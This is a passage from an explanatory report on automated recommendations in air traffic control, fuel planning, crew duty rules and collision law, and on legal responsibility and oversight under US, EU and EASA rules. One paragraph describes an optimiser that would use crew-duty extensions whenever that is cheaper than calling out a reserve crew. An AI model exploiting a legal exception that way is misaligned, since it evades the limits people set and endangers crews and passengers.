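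Real weather may have a smaller effect than this. Kang (2017), in *Changing Fuel Loading Behavior to Improve Airline Fuel Efficiency*, measured errors in a different kind of forecast, predicted fuel burn, for 368,607 flights by a major US airline. A forecast of thunderstorms at the destination raised the standard deviation of those errors by about 22%. An increase of that size would still make violations in the example about 12 times as likely. Flights with thunderstorms forecast also burned about 2.2 minutes' more fuel, relative to plan, than similar flights without that forecast. A planner has to add that kind of bias to the margin separately, because the formula assumes that errors average zero.

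The bell curve is the weaker assumption. For the Airbus A319s in Kang's data, a bell curve with the recorded average and spread predicts that 95% of flights will need no more than 5.5 minutes of fuel beyond the plan, which is very close to the true figure of 5.7. For 99% of flights, it predicts 11.8 minutes, but the true figure was 16.0. The curve underestimated the 99% figure for all eight aircraft types in the data. It seems to describe common errors well but underestimate rare ones, and a 1-in-10,000 error is much rarer than the 1-in-100 errors it already underestimates.

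Without the bell curve, the formula loses most of its practical value. If planners know only the average and σ, the best general guarantee is Cantelli's inequality, which limits the chance of an error more than z standard deviations in the dangerous direction to at most 1/(1 + z²). For that limit to be 1 in 10,000, z must be about 100. With a σ of 0.5 miles, the controller would have to keep aircraft 55 miles apart. Developers can instead estimate the rare errors directly from past records, but 10,000 comparable flights would contain only about one example.

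Some dangers, such as a pilot mishearing an instruction or a radio failing, are not forecast errors of this kind. If the records used to estimate σ don't include such events, no choice of z will properly allow for them.

### Project Bluebird's test of two air traffic agents

Air traffic instructors look for protection against such events, and they did so when two computer agents took a trainee's exam. The exam was part of Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the main British air traffic control company, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted the five-month basic course that NATS gives new controllers, which has to meet the UK regulator's requirements.

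The agents controlled traffic in a detailed simulation of Medway, a fictional airspace that the NATS college uses for training. Their developers could practise on about 30 exercises but did not see the three exam exercises, which lasted half an hour each. An instructor watched every run, graded it and wrote a report. A separate assessor then read the reports and judged the agent satisfactory or unsatisfactory in four areas: safety, controlling, planning, and coordination (handing aircraft to the next sector as agreed). A candidate must be satisfactory in all four to pass. The agents sent their instructions through the software, so they did not have to talk to pilots.

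One agent, Hawk, follows rules that its developers took from training materials and expert interviews. The other, Falcon, is an optimiser that adjusts each aircraft's planned route and height.

To check whether the grades were reliable, Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors grade each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by the agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59 and Kendall's W was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement on both measures. This is far better than chance, but two instructors could still easily disagree about a single run. The instructors graded the agents about as consistently as they graded the trainees.

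| Agent and date of test | Judged satisfactory | Judged unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four areas |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Falcon did well at coordination because its developers had made the agreed exit conditions a constraint. Hawk improved after its developers acted on the written reports. In January, for example, the assessor criticised its short-term plans for not always accounting for the wider situation. The developers changed its rules so that it detected conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position sooner, and in August the assessor was satisfied.

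The safety grades are harder to understand at first, because neither agent let aircraft get too close in the runs the assessor described. But safety was "not ensured" in several situations with Falcon, and the assessor counted one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation by Hawk.

Controllers ensure separation by giving instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. Suppose one aircraft is flying level at 30,000 feet and another, at 26,000 feet on a crossing path, wants to climb to 34,000. The controller expects the second aircraft to be well above the first before their paths cross. She could clear it to climb all the way, and on most days this would work. To ensure separation, she clears it only to 29,000 feet until the two have passed. If it climbs slowly, or its radio fails, the aircraft are still at least 1,000 feet apart. Climbing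 in two stages uses a little more fuel and requires a second instruction.

When nothing goes wrong, both methods get the two aircraft past each other safely, so a developer who scores an agent only by how close the aircraft came will miss the difference. Training on such scores also does little to steer an agent toward the safer method. The instructors could see the difference because they judged each instruction by what would have happened if something had gone wrong. Separation can also be ensured without calculating probabilities, which helps with events too rare to appear in the records.

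All of this knowledge can be put into words. The college teaches the method, and the assessor could count each failure to use it, so developers can write it into software. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Mallard that works this way. Mallard is meant for airspace with fixed, satellite-guided routes. It places aircraft in parallel lanes 7 miles apart, although the limit is 5 miles. Before giving an instruction, it simulates the result with different winds, slow pilot responses and 15 minutes of lost communication, and it rejects any plan in which aircraft get too close.

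In early results, Mallard resolved conflicts in simplified scenarios, and British controllers who went through examples with its developers found that its behaviour matched their own reasoning. However, Mallard protects only against the kinds of trouble its developers thought to simulate, although procedures taught at a college have the same limitation.

Hawk, a rule-based system, and Falcon, an optimiser, were prototypes still in development, so their grades do not show the limits of the best AI models of late 2026. Even with hand-written rules, Hawk went from none of the four competencies to three in seven months. However, the exam covers only the fundamentals, and an agent that passed it would, like a trainee, still have much to learn before controlling real traffic.

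### Do dispatchers carry too much fuel?

The Bluebird agents left too little margin, but people can leave too much. Fuel is a good test of this because airlines record each flight's expected and actual fuel burn. In the US studies, discretionary fuel means the extra fuel dispatchers add for possible delays and bad weather, plus fuel for alternate airports that the rules do not require.

Many airlines' planning systems suggest how much contingency fuel to carry, an amount called statistical contingency fuel (SCF). At the US airline that researchers have studied most, the system compares planned and actual fuel burn for flights on the same route at the same hour over the past year. SCF99 is meant to be enough for 99% of such flights to land without using their reserve, and SCF95 is meant to be enough for 95%.

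Ryerson, Hansen and colleagues (2015), in *Landing on empty*, found that dispatchers at this airline were much more cautious. Their summary of the work for the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, *Should Maximum Contingency Fuel be Regulated for U.S. Civil Aviation?*, covers about 570,000 domestic flights between June 2012 and May 2013. Three-quarters carried at least 13 minutes of contingency fuel beyond SCF99. Most aircraft burn about one extra pound of fuel to carry ten pounds for 2,000 miles. Carrying the contingency fuel above SCF99 and the fuel for alternate airports that weren't required accounted for 1.04% of the fuel a typical flight burned, and cost the airline $51.7 million a year. Ryerson and colleagues proposed that dispatchers load SCF99 instead.

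They also put the direct cost of a diversion at about $25,000. The airline ran about 720,000 flights a year, so by a rough calculation the extra fuel cost about $72 per flight and would pay for itself if it prevented one diversion in every 350 flights. By definition, only about one flight in 100 needs more than SCF99, so the extra fuel is worth buying if roughly three in ten of those flights would otherwise have diverted. That share depends partly on whether captains are willing to use some of their reserve. The dispatchers probably did load too much, but the 13 unused minutes on most flights are weaker evidence of this than they seem.

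Kang, who studied the same airline, used the fuel dispatchers loaded to infer how strongly they wanted to avoid running short. He adapted a model of how a newsagent decides how many papers to stock. If p is the cost of being one minute of fuel short and q is the cost of carrying one minute too many, the policy with the lowest expected cost is to load enough to cover a share p/(p + q) of flights. For the 96 dispatchers who had each handled more than 100 flights, the average ratio of p to q was about 1,200, meaning they behaved as if using a minute of reserve was 1,200 times as bad as carrying an unneeded minute of fuel.

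A ratio of 1,200 means accepting about a 1 in 1,200 chance of using the reserve. In the margin formula, that corresponds to a z of about 3.1, compared with 2.3 for SCF99. We can infer from this how cautious the dispatchers were, but not that they were wrong, because Kang did not independently work out what being a minute short should cost.

Kang's own proposals avoid this dispute by aiming for the dispatchers' level of safety with less fuel. The existing SCF assumes a bell curve and ignores the aircraft type and the day's weather forecast. One of Kang's alternatives uses machine learning to predict the fuel burn and a range around it, then loads fuel up to the top of the range. At first it was less safe than the dispatchers. With a 99% range, 0.3% to 0.4% of test flights would have landed using some of their reserve, compared with at most 0.03% under the dispatchers. Kang then scaled the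 recommendations up until they matched the dispatchers' record, and still estimated savings of $61.5 million a year.

The estimate assumes that dispatchers would load exactly what the tool recommended. The claim of equal safety also rests on few events. The largest group had 52,911 test flights, so the rates of 0.03% for the dispatchers and 0.02% for the tool amount to about 16 and 11 flights.

Kang's other method, quantile regression, estimates the 95% or 99% level directly from the weather, traffic and aircraft type, without assuming a bell curve. He and his supervisor, Hansen, later published a version of it in *Quantile Regression–Based Estimation of Dynamic Statistical Contingency Fuel*. *Contingency Fuel Prediction with Explainable Machine Learning for Airline Operations* (Lothaller, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to a major European airline, whose own statistical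 model dates from 1986, using data from 537,057 flights. The researchers tested their model on the last four months of flights, which they had kept out of its training. At the same level of safety, it cut the fuel burned in carrying excess contingency fuel by about 11%. If the airline instead burned as much as before, 22.2% fewer flights would begin using the fuel meant for reaching an alternate airport.

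The 11% was worth about $162,000 over the four months, or roughly $2 per flight, and Lothaller and colleagues acknowledge that the old model already worked well. They also point out that their own model learned from flights on which dispatchers had added fuel for expected bad weather or congestion, but its target did not count that fuel. If dispatchers came to trust the model and stopped adding the extra fuel, the recommendations could be too low. Rasmussen had described the same problem, in which one person's margin depends on precautions that somebody else may drop.

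### What dispatchers and captains say in reply

Dispatchers describe the extra fuel as a precaution for when they can't check everything. For *Managing variability*, Munro and Mogford spent time over five months with 15 dispatchers, chief dispatchers and air traffic coordinators at three US airlines. Each dispatcher planned some flights while monitoring others, and feared missing a detail in the weather reports and notices. "The more flights you give me to work, the more conservative I become," one told them. Another said fuel was the one safety factor dispatchers controlled: "If I can't consider everything, I can at least put on more fuel."

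If they are right, some of the extra fuel makes up for dispatchers' lack of time rather than for any risk in the flight. An airline might save more by assigning dispatchers fewer flights, or by giving them software that shows what has changed, than by telling them to trust SCF99.

Some of the margin, however, came from habits whose combined effect nobody had calculated. One dispatcher calculated that an aircraft would need 270 pounds of fuel to taxi out and rounded it up to 300. He did the same for the other parts of the flight, and dispatchers often rounded up the total as well. At one airline, dispatchers routinely added 1,000 pounds to the expected weight of the loaded aircraft so that they would not have to recalculate the fuel for every late passenger. The load planners had already added 1,000 pounds of their own. This saved work, but the total of 2,000 pounds was not based on a judgement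 about any particular flight.

Dispatchers do respond to uncertainty. Hao, Hansen and Ryerson (2016), in *Fueling for contingencies*, found that dispatchers loaded 0.88 minutes more contingency fuel for each extra minute in the standard deviation of a flight's time in the air, whereas a z of 3.1 would require about three. The comparison is rough, because planners can predict some of the variation in flight times. Still, it suggests that dispatchers load a generous amount on every flight and adjust it too little for the difficult ones, where a good statistical tool could help them most.

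Captains also add fuel, and in 2022 one of them wrote to CHIRP, a British confidential safety reporting programme, to object to how his airline judged this. The airline had begun sending captains a chart comparing how often each of them loaded more than the statistical figure. According to CHIRP's *Fuel Tables*, he complained that the airline described fuel left over after landing as "not required", when it was only "not used". His objection is reasonable, because a captain who takes extra fuel for a one in ten chance of a long delay will usually land with it still in the tanks, and may have been right every time. To judge him fairly, the airline would have to check his estimates over many flights, as it could with a controller's estimates about a spare aircraft.

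The airline replied that it did not reward captains for taking less fuel or criticise them for taking more, and that low-fuel events had not changed since the charts began. It wanted captains to ask whether today's flight was the one in 20 that would need more than SCF95. CHIRP thought some captains probably do carry too much out of habit, but that others habitually take the minimum, and that less experienced captains might feel pressure from the chart.

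The statistical figure came from the last 100 flights, so about five of them determined what counted as a one-in-20 day. When Storm Eunice hit Britain in February 2022, the airline added fuel to every flight and chose alternate airports away from the strongest winds, rather than relying on that figure.

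## Legal constraints and responsibility for the decision

Minimum fuel and minimum separation are legal limits as well as safety limits, and software can check a plan against them by arithmetic. Other laws depend on why a flight is late or whether somebody behaved reasonably, which is harder for software to check. The law also specifies who must make certain decisions. Many critics of automated recommendations base their argument on this requirement, because a computer cannot be held responsible for what it recommends, however good the recommendation is.

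### Rules that need only arithmetic

An airport curfew is one of the simplest legal constraints. Sydney's runs from 11 pm to 6 am, and an optimiser can apply it to an ordinary airliner by discarding any plan that has the aircraft landing during those hours. Rules on crew hours are more complicated, but software can check most of them in the same way.

Part 117 of the federal aviation regulations limits a pilot's flight duty period at US passenger airlines. This period starts when she has to report for work and ends when the aircraft parks after her last flight. The limit depends on when she starts and how many flights she has. It is 13 hours for a two-pilot crew who start between 07:00 and 11:59 and have three or four flights.

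Under *14 C.F.R. § 117.19*, the captain and the airline may extend a pilot's maximum flight duty period by up to two hours if "unforeseen operational circumstances" arise before take-off. A pilot can have only one extension of more than 30 minutes before her next rest of at least 30 hours. An extension before take-off also must not take her past her cumulative limits, according to the text in omb.report's *§ 117.19 Flight duty period extensions*. One of these limits is 60 hours of flight duty in any 168 hours (seven days).

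Suppose that a crew reported at 08:40 for four flights. Because an inbound aircraft is late, they would now park at 22:25 after the last one. A program can check each pilot as follows:

1. Thirteen hours from 08:40 is 21:40, so the new plan is 45 minutes over the basic limit.
2. Forty-five minutes is within the two-hour maximum, but it would use up the pilot's one extension of more than 30 minutes.
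3. The program looks back over the 168 hours before she reported, a step set out in *FAQ*, an online guide to Part 117. If it finds another extension of more than 30 minutes and no 30-hour rest since, she can have only 30 minutes this time and must finish by 22:10. Here it finds none.
4. Apart from today, she has 46 hours of flight duty in the seven days that end at 22:25. Today's 13 hours 45 minutes would bring the total to 59 hours 45 minutes, just inside the limit of 60. With another half-hour earlier in the week, she could not take the flight.

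The crew's flight time has a separate limit, nine hours in this case, which nobody can extend before take-off. If something unforeseen happens after take-off, pilots may exceed the limit by as much as they need to land safely, as omb.report's *§ 117.11 Flight time limitation* shows. The program therefore also has to check whether the aircraft has taken off.

A computer can make these checks for every pilot in the airline within seconds, while a crew scheduler at the end of a night shift could easily miss an extension from six days ago. The case for relying on software is strong for rules like these, provided the crew records are up to date.

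The rule's wording can still be read in more than one way. A letter from the FAA's lawyers describes an airline that believed it could ask for a second extension as long as the flight number did not change, while the person who had written to the lawyers thought this broke the rule. Two schedulers might read the rule differently and each make a few mistakes, but a developer has to choose one reading, and the program then applies it to every crew.

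### Exceptions that depend on the facts

So far the program has shown only that an extension would fit within the numerical limits. The crew can have one only if the circumstances were unforeseen. In a legal interpretation, the FAA (2014) quoted the definition of such circumstances: "an unplanned event of insufficient duration to allow for adjustments to schedules". The examples in Part 117 are unforecast weather, equipment faults and air traffic delays that nobody could reasonably have expected. The FAA was replying to a man who had asked how long such an event must last, but the definition gives no number of minutes. According to the FAA (2013), the main pilots' union had also written with several scenarios that it thought did not justify an extension.

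The delay was probably unforeseen if a sensor failed at five o'clock that day, but the airline could have expected it if the same inbound flight has been 45 minutes late on most Fridays this summer. Software can search the records and report that the flight was late on 9 of the last 12 Fridays. That would help whoever has to decide, but the rule does not specify how many late Fridays make a delay foreseeable.

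Better forecasting may narrow the exception. Suppose that at nine in the morning the airline's own tool gave a 60% chance that this crew would run out of hours, and the airline kept the plan. If the crew did run out that evening, the airline would have difficulty calling the overrun unforeseen. It would have a better case if the forecast had been 10%, although the definition sets no threshold.

An optimiser can also misuse the exception. If its developer sets the limit at 15 hours, with a penalty for the last two, it will use those hours whenever that is cheaper than calling out a reserve crew. Airlines must report extensions of more than 30 minutes to the FAA within 10 days. They must also take corrective action if the cause was within their control, as the FAA reminded its inspectors in *N 8900.764*, issued in January 2026. A safer design would keep the limit at 13 hours and have the tool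 point out that an extension might be available.

According to training slides from the FAA, the captain must agree to every extension, however short. A Canadian rule for private operators, as it stood in October 2024, is more explicit. The Government of Canada's *Canadian Aviation Regulations* (2018) allowed up to three more hours if something unforeseen happened after the crew started work and if the next rest was longer by at least the same amount. The captain also had to consult the other crew members and consider the extension "safe to do so". Software can check the three hours and the rest, and can help determine whether the event was unforeseen, but the last condition depends on what the captain thinks.

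Part 117 similarly forbids an airline to let a pilot continue once he has reported that he is too tired, even if he has five legal hours left. So the flight with the late aircraft cannot legally depart with a captain who has made that report.

### Open texture and good seamanship

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why lawmakers cannot eliminate such questions from the law. His best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but people could disagree about a bicycle or a child's electric car. General words have a core of clear cases and a fringe of doubtful ones, a feature Hart called open texture. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not settled what they want to happen in an unexpected case until it comes up. They could fix the answer in advance, but the rule would then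 sometimes cover cases they would have wanted to leave out.

On Hart's account, every rule has some open texture, which means its application is uncertain in borderline cases. This uncertainty hardly matters in most duty-time cases, but a rule whose key words are open-textured, such as "reasonable" or "safe", needs judgement nearly every time it is applied.

The international regulations for preventing collisions at sea contain both precise rules and rules that require judgement. One ship is overtaking another if it approaches from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam, the line straight out from its side. When two power-driven ships are crossing, the one with the other on its starboard (right) side must keep out of the way. A program with good radar data can apply both of these rules. But ships must also travel at a "safe speed" and avoid collisions with due regard to "good seamanship".

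Under Rule 2 of *COLREG* (2026), nothing in the rules excuses a ship, its owner, master or crew for neglecting a precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen". A master can therefore be at fault even after following every other rule. Special circumstances may also make "a departure from these Rules necessary to avoid immediate danger", so a master can be right to break a rule.

The U.S. Naval Institute's *Good Seamanship* (1937) described the same duty, under earlier rules, as following the recognised practice of skilled seamen. The duty could cover what a mariner did before the ships came close as well as the final manoeuvre. Because the standard comes from the profession, if skilled seamen change how they use radar or how early they slow down, the legal duty changes too, without any amendment to the rules. This shared, changing standard is close to Collins's collective tacit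 knowledge, and a program that learned good seamanship from old court cases would gradually go out of date.

Suppose a ship in a busy strait has a tanker crossing from its right and a ferry crossing from its left. The ship must turn or slow down to keep out of the tanker's way, but it must also hold its course and speed because the ferry is supposed to keep clear of it. It cannot do both, and the crossing rules deal with two ships at a time and do not rank these duties. An experienced master might have slowed down ten minutes earlier, before either duty applied. Once both apply, the best choice depends on the depth of the water, the room to turn and whether the ferry seems to have seen the ship.

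Software may be able to apply such rules despite their open texture. A learned model can recognise chairs without a definition, and another might learn to recognise unsafe speeds from past collisions and near misses. A language model can process more court judgments than any master has read. People also apply these rules inconsistently, and a court may decide years later that an experienced master was wrong.

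It is harder to check whether 14 knots was a safe speed in that fog than to check that 08:40 plus 13 hours is 21:40, because nobody can look up the answer. A developer who turns "safe speed" into a formula has written a new and more precise rule, which a court need not accept. Following the formula may keep ships further apart than most masters do, but it does not guarantee that a ship has obeyed the law.

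### Who has to decide

US aviation law assigns some decisions to particular people. Under § 91.3 of the federal regulations, the captain is the "final authority" on the aircraft's operation. In an in-flight emergency that needs immediate action, the captain may break any of the general flight rules "to the extent required to meet that emergency". For airlines, § 121.557 similarly lets the captain take any action he or she considers necessary in such an emergency. If the dispatcher learns of an emergency that needs an immediate decision and cannot reach the captain, the dispatcher must declare the emergency and act.

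Under the FAA's *§ 121.533 Responsibility for operational control* (2014), the captain and dispatcher are "jointly responsible" before departure for planning, delaying and releasing a domestic flight. The dispatcher must cancel or replan the flight if either of them thinks it cannot operate safely as planned. Both sign the release, and may do so only if "they both believe" that the flight can be made safely, according to the eCFR's *§ 121.663 Responsibility for dispatch release*. Either can therefore stop a flight, even if the other and the airline want it to go and the software recommends it.

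Similarly, an international convention on safety at sea forbids shipowners from stopping a ship's master from making a decision that is, in the master's professional judgement, necessary for safety.

This legal authority does not protect people from pressure. In January 2000, the crew of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 had trouble with the controls and discussed a diversion to Los Angeles with the airline's staff, who raised concerns about the schedule. The aircraft crashed off California, killing all 88 people on board. A worn and poorly lubricated part in the tail caused the crash, not the conversation. The accident investigators still recommended that the FAA tell airlines not to suggest continuing a flight for scheduling reasons, according to the FAA's *AC 120 101 CHG 1*. Recovery software that ranks "continue to destination" first because a diversion is expensive could put the same pressure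 on a crew, who would have no person to argue with.

The rules require the dispatcher to believe that the flight will be safe, but they do not tell her how to reach that belief, so she has considerable freedom to use software. She already relies on weather forecasts that she could not have produced. She may also reasonably rely on a fuel calculation from a tool that has usually been right, but she must still judge for herself whether the flight will be safe.

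### The argument from responsibility

Many people think that this is how things should stay. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Somebody must be answerable for any decision that could kill people.
2. A computer program cannot be answerable. It has no licence to lose, owns nothing and cannot go to prison.
3. Therefore a program must not make such decisions, and its recommendation cannot replace the person who does.

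People who use this argument often confuse the claim that the law requires a person to decide with the claim that it ought to. The law does require this for an American airline's dispatch release, but legislators can change that law, and the requirement does not apply everywhere. Protective relays cut off power lines without anyone's approval, and some metro trains have no driver. In those cases, the company that runs the system is responsible for it. Even § 121.533 makes the airline responsible for operational control, alongside the captain and the dispatcher.

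This weakens the argument for the second claim, because someone can be responsible for a decision without making it. An airline that had to pay for every accident its software caused would have a strong reason to buy good software. To show that the law ought to require a person, supporters have to explain what a person adds when the company is already responsible.

There are some good reasons to hold a person responsible for the decision. A dispatcher who could lose her certificate has a reason to refuse a plan that her employer would like, and she can refuse it before the flight leaves, while a court can only act afterwards. People who are harmed may also feel they are owed an explanation by someone who considered the risk to them and could have chosen differently. The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised another worry in 2004. The makers of a machine that learns cannot fully predict what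 it will do, and its users cannot fully control it, so there may be nobody it is fair to blame, a problem he called the responsibility gap.

A law that makes companies pay whether or not they were at fault would compensate victims despite this gap, but it would not give them anyone to blame. If software one day makes a certain decision more safely than people do, keeping a person in charge so that someone is answerable will lead to more deaths. The answers above would then have to justify those deaths. They might do so in the case of refusing unsafe plans, since a dispatcher who rightly refuses a plan also saves lives, but extra deaths are harder to defend for the sake of a better explanation.

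A more practical objection is that the person who signs may have no real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. She argued that blame for failures of automated systems tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little influence over what happened.

After a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. They did charge the woman in the driver's seat, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She could have braked, and accident investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But they also criticised Uber, which had designed the job, for supervising its operators poorly and for doing too little to counter the way people's attention drifts when they rarely have to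 intervene.

Trade unions make a similar point about workplaces. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift driver whose vehicle uses AI to detect people and brake. The system fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes, and it gives no warning. It also keeps no record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault, so the driver cannot show that he was not to blame. Ståhl and Romani want accountability to rest with those who design, make and deploy the technology.

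A forklift driver whose brake acts automatically has less control than someone who can reject a recommendation. How much less depends on the job. If a dispatcher releases 60 flights in a ten-hour shift, she has at most ten minutes for each, including time spent monitoring flights already in the air. It is fair to hold her responsible for a bad plan if she had time to examine it, could see the facts behind it and could refuse it without being punished. If any of these conditions is missing, her signature mainly protects the people who gave her the plan.

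### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union has tried to write some of these conditions into law. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of the duties it imposes concern "high-risk" systems. Article 14, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and "disregard, override or reverse" it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions particularly for systems that give recommendations. A separate article requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

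Being aware of automation bias is a modest requirement. Whether overseers who know about the bias catch more errors is a separate question, to be answered by evidence on how people use recommendations. Article 14 also does not require anyone to give the overseer enough time.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates, and the industries that Article 14 reaches, are as follows:

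| Operation | Does Article 14 apply directly? |
|---|---|
| Electricity, gas, heating and water supply; road traffic | Yes, to AI safety components, from 2 December 2027 |
| Some process-plant equipment, such as pressure vessels | Yes, to AI safety components of products that need outside assessment, from 2 August 2028 |
| Aviation, railways and ships' equipment | No, but EU lawmakers must take the requirements into account in each industry's own rules |
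| Machinery, such as forklifts | No, but equivalent requirements must apply under machinery law by 2 August 2028 |

Many systems already in use will remain exempt for longer. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, an infrastructure system in use before December 2027 is exempt unless its design changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. Ståhl and Romani object that moving machinery to separate rules leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* says the protection was moved rather than dropped, which will be true if the Commission meets its deadline.

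How the law treats an AI system depends on whether it counts as a safety component. The Omnibus excludes AI that only assists users or improves performance in ways unrelated to safety, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. An airline's recovery optimiser would usually seem to fall under the exclusion, but it would look more like a safety component if it assigned a flight to a crew who were too tired to fly.

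The European Commission interprets the term narrowly for infrastructure in its draft guidelines. Its *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of a tool that warns a grid control centre of a coming outage so that an operator can switch loads. The Commission does not consider this tool high-risk, because it is one precaution among several and only adds to the operator's options. A forecast of grid imbalances is not high-risk either, although the Commission accepts that an error in it could affect grid stability. But a tool that detects unusual patterns in grid data to support decisions about load, stability or shutdowns is high-risk. Two engineers could easily disagree about which description fits their product.

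The Commission has a reason for drawing the line here, since grids have independent protection and heavy duties on every forecasting tool might discourage companies from using helpful ones. Still, it is odd that a recommendation tool can fall outside the high-risk category partly because a person decides what to do with its advice, and that the law that should help this person oversee it then does not apply. The guidelines may change, since they were still a draft when consultation closed on 23 June 2026, two weeks before the EU adopted the new definition.

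### Aviation's separate route

For aviation, the details will come from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which drafts the EU's technical rules for aircraft and airlines. In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) divides AI into four levels:

| Level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision |
| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide |
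| 2 | Works with a person, and decides or acts automatically under that person's oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time |

Most automated recommendations belong at level 1 of EASA's scale. That scale is coarser than the ten-point scale of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, and a tool that narrows a thousand plans to three is at the same level as one that only draws a weather map.

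EASA makes up for this by looking at how much people rely on a tool. If someone fully and independently verifies the output, the tool may not need formal qualification (showing the regulator that it is fit for purpose). If a safety-related activity relies on the output without such a check, the tool should meet a qualification standard that matches the risk. This deals with the moral crumple zone better than the Commission's examples do, because a dispatcher who approves plans she has no time to examine would not count as a check. EASA also warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

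These are still plans. EASA published its first proposed rules, covering levels 1 and 2, on 10 November 2025, as Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). EASA plans a second proposal that would apply the general rules to each part of aviation. One system shown at EASA's September conference compares options for pilots in difficult situations, and its maker stresses that the pilot still makes the decision.

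EASA is already looking beyond that arrangement. In June 2026 it published a concept paper on level 3, where the user may be "either remotely present, or not present during the operation" (EASA, 2026). In its conference paper, EASA lists questions for regulators to ask companies that want to use AI. One is who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation, which EASA does not answer there. If nobody is present to believe that a flight is safe, a rule like the American one on dispatch releases would have to change, and the company or the manufacturer would probably have to take over responsibility.

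### The position in the United States

American rules on captains and dispatchers apply regardless of the software an airline uses. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety proposed introducing AI gradually under existing aviation rules. It also advised people to treat AI as a tool, not a person, which leaves responsibility with those who design and use it.

A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires federal agencies to provide human oversight of the "high-impact" AI systems they use, along with the testing and training that members of Congress asked about in the case of SMART. The Department of Transportation's classification of SMART therefore affects what the FAA must do for the managers and controllers who receive its advice. The memorandum does not bind private companies, so an airline that bought a similar tool would not have to meet these requirements, though its dispatchers would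 still have to sign the release.

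## Whether a recommendation can replace experienced judgement

An American airline dispatcher has to sign each flight release, whatever software her airline buys, but lawmakers could drop that rule if automated recommendations turned out to be better than her decisions. People who favor replacing experienced judgement think recommendations are already better for many decisions, or soon will be.

Supporters of automated recommendations can argue that software should be judged by its results, since passengers care whether a plan works, not how anyone arrived at it. On this view, software does not need to know what experienced people know. It should also be compared with the judgement that is actually available, which at four in the morning is often that of a tired controller watching forty other flights, rather than with the best controller on a good day. Software applies the same method at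 every hour, and an improvement to it reaches every desk at once, whereas the airline loses much of a controller's skill when she retires. Supporters can also point to seventy years of research comparing experts with formulas, most of it in psychology and medicine.

### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a short book about two ways of predicting what people will do. A professional can form an opinion from the information, or a formula can combine it by fixed rules. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two, on questions such as which prisoners would reoffend on parole and which students would do well. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the professionals.

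*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) counted the results of 136 studies that compared professionals' predictions with a formula's. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the professionals were clearly more accurate in 8. In seven of those eight, the professionals had more information than the formula. A full meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and professionals in 6% to 16%. When the two are equally accurate, the formula still has a practical advantage because it costs less to use.

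Consistency explains much of a formula's advantage over experienced judgement. Suppose a controller's usual method of estimating repair times has a typical error of 20 minutes, and her mood, workload and the last repair she dealt with add a random error of 15 minutes. If the two errors are unrelated, her total error is √(20² + 15²) = 25 minutes. A formula that copied her usual method without the random part would have an error of only 20 minutes, even though it uses no information that she lacks.

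The psychologist Lewis Goldberg found this effect among real experts in 1970. He fitted formulas to the judgements of 29 clinicians who had classified patients from a personality test, and the formulas were usually more accurate than the clinicians themselves. An adviser to private flyers expresses a similar view in AIN's *AI in Business Aviation* (2026), saying he uses simple statistical regression for some tasks "because it works consistently".

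The research is weaker evidence on whether people or formulas are better at finding facts, because most of the studies gave both much the same information. Operations controllers spend much of the day finding things out, for example by telephoning stations, which a formula cannot do. The studies also tested predictions about people, not plans that several departments had to carry out. They do suggest that a controller who learns something useful by telephone should often enter it into the software as a fact or a probability, rather than weigh it against everything else in her head.

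### Broken legs

Meehl himself gave the best-known reason for overruling a formula. In his example, a formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the injury should ignore the prediction. The injury is decisive and easy to check, but so rare that the formula does not allow for it. An operations controller who hears that the replacement aircraft has no working toilets has the same kind of reason to overrule an automated recommendation.

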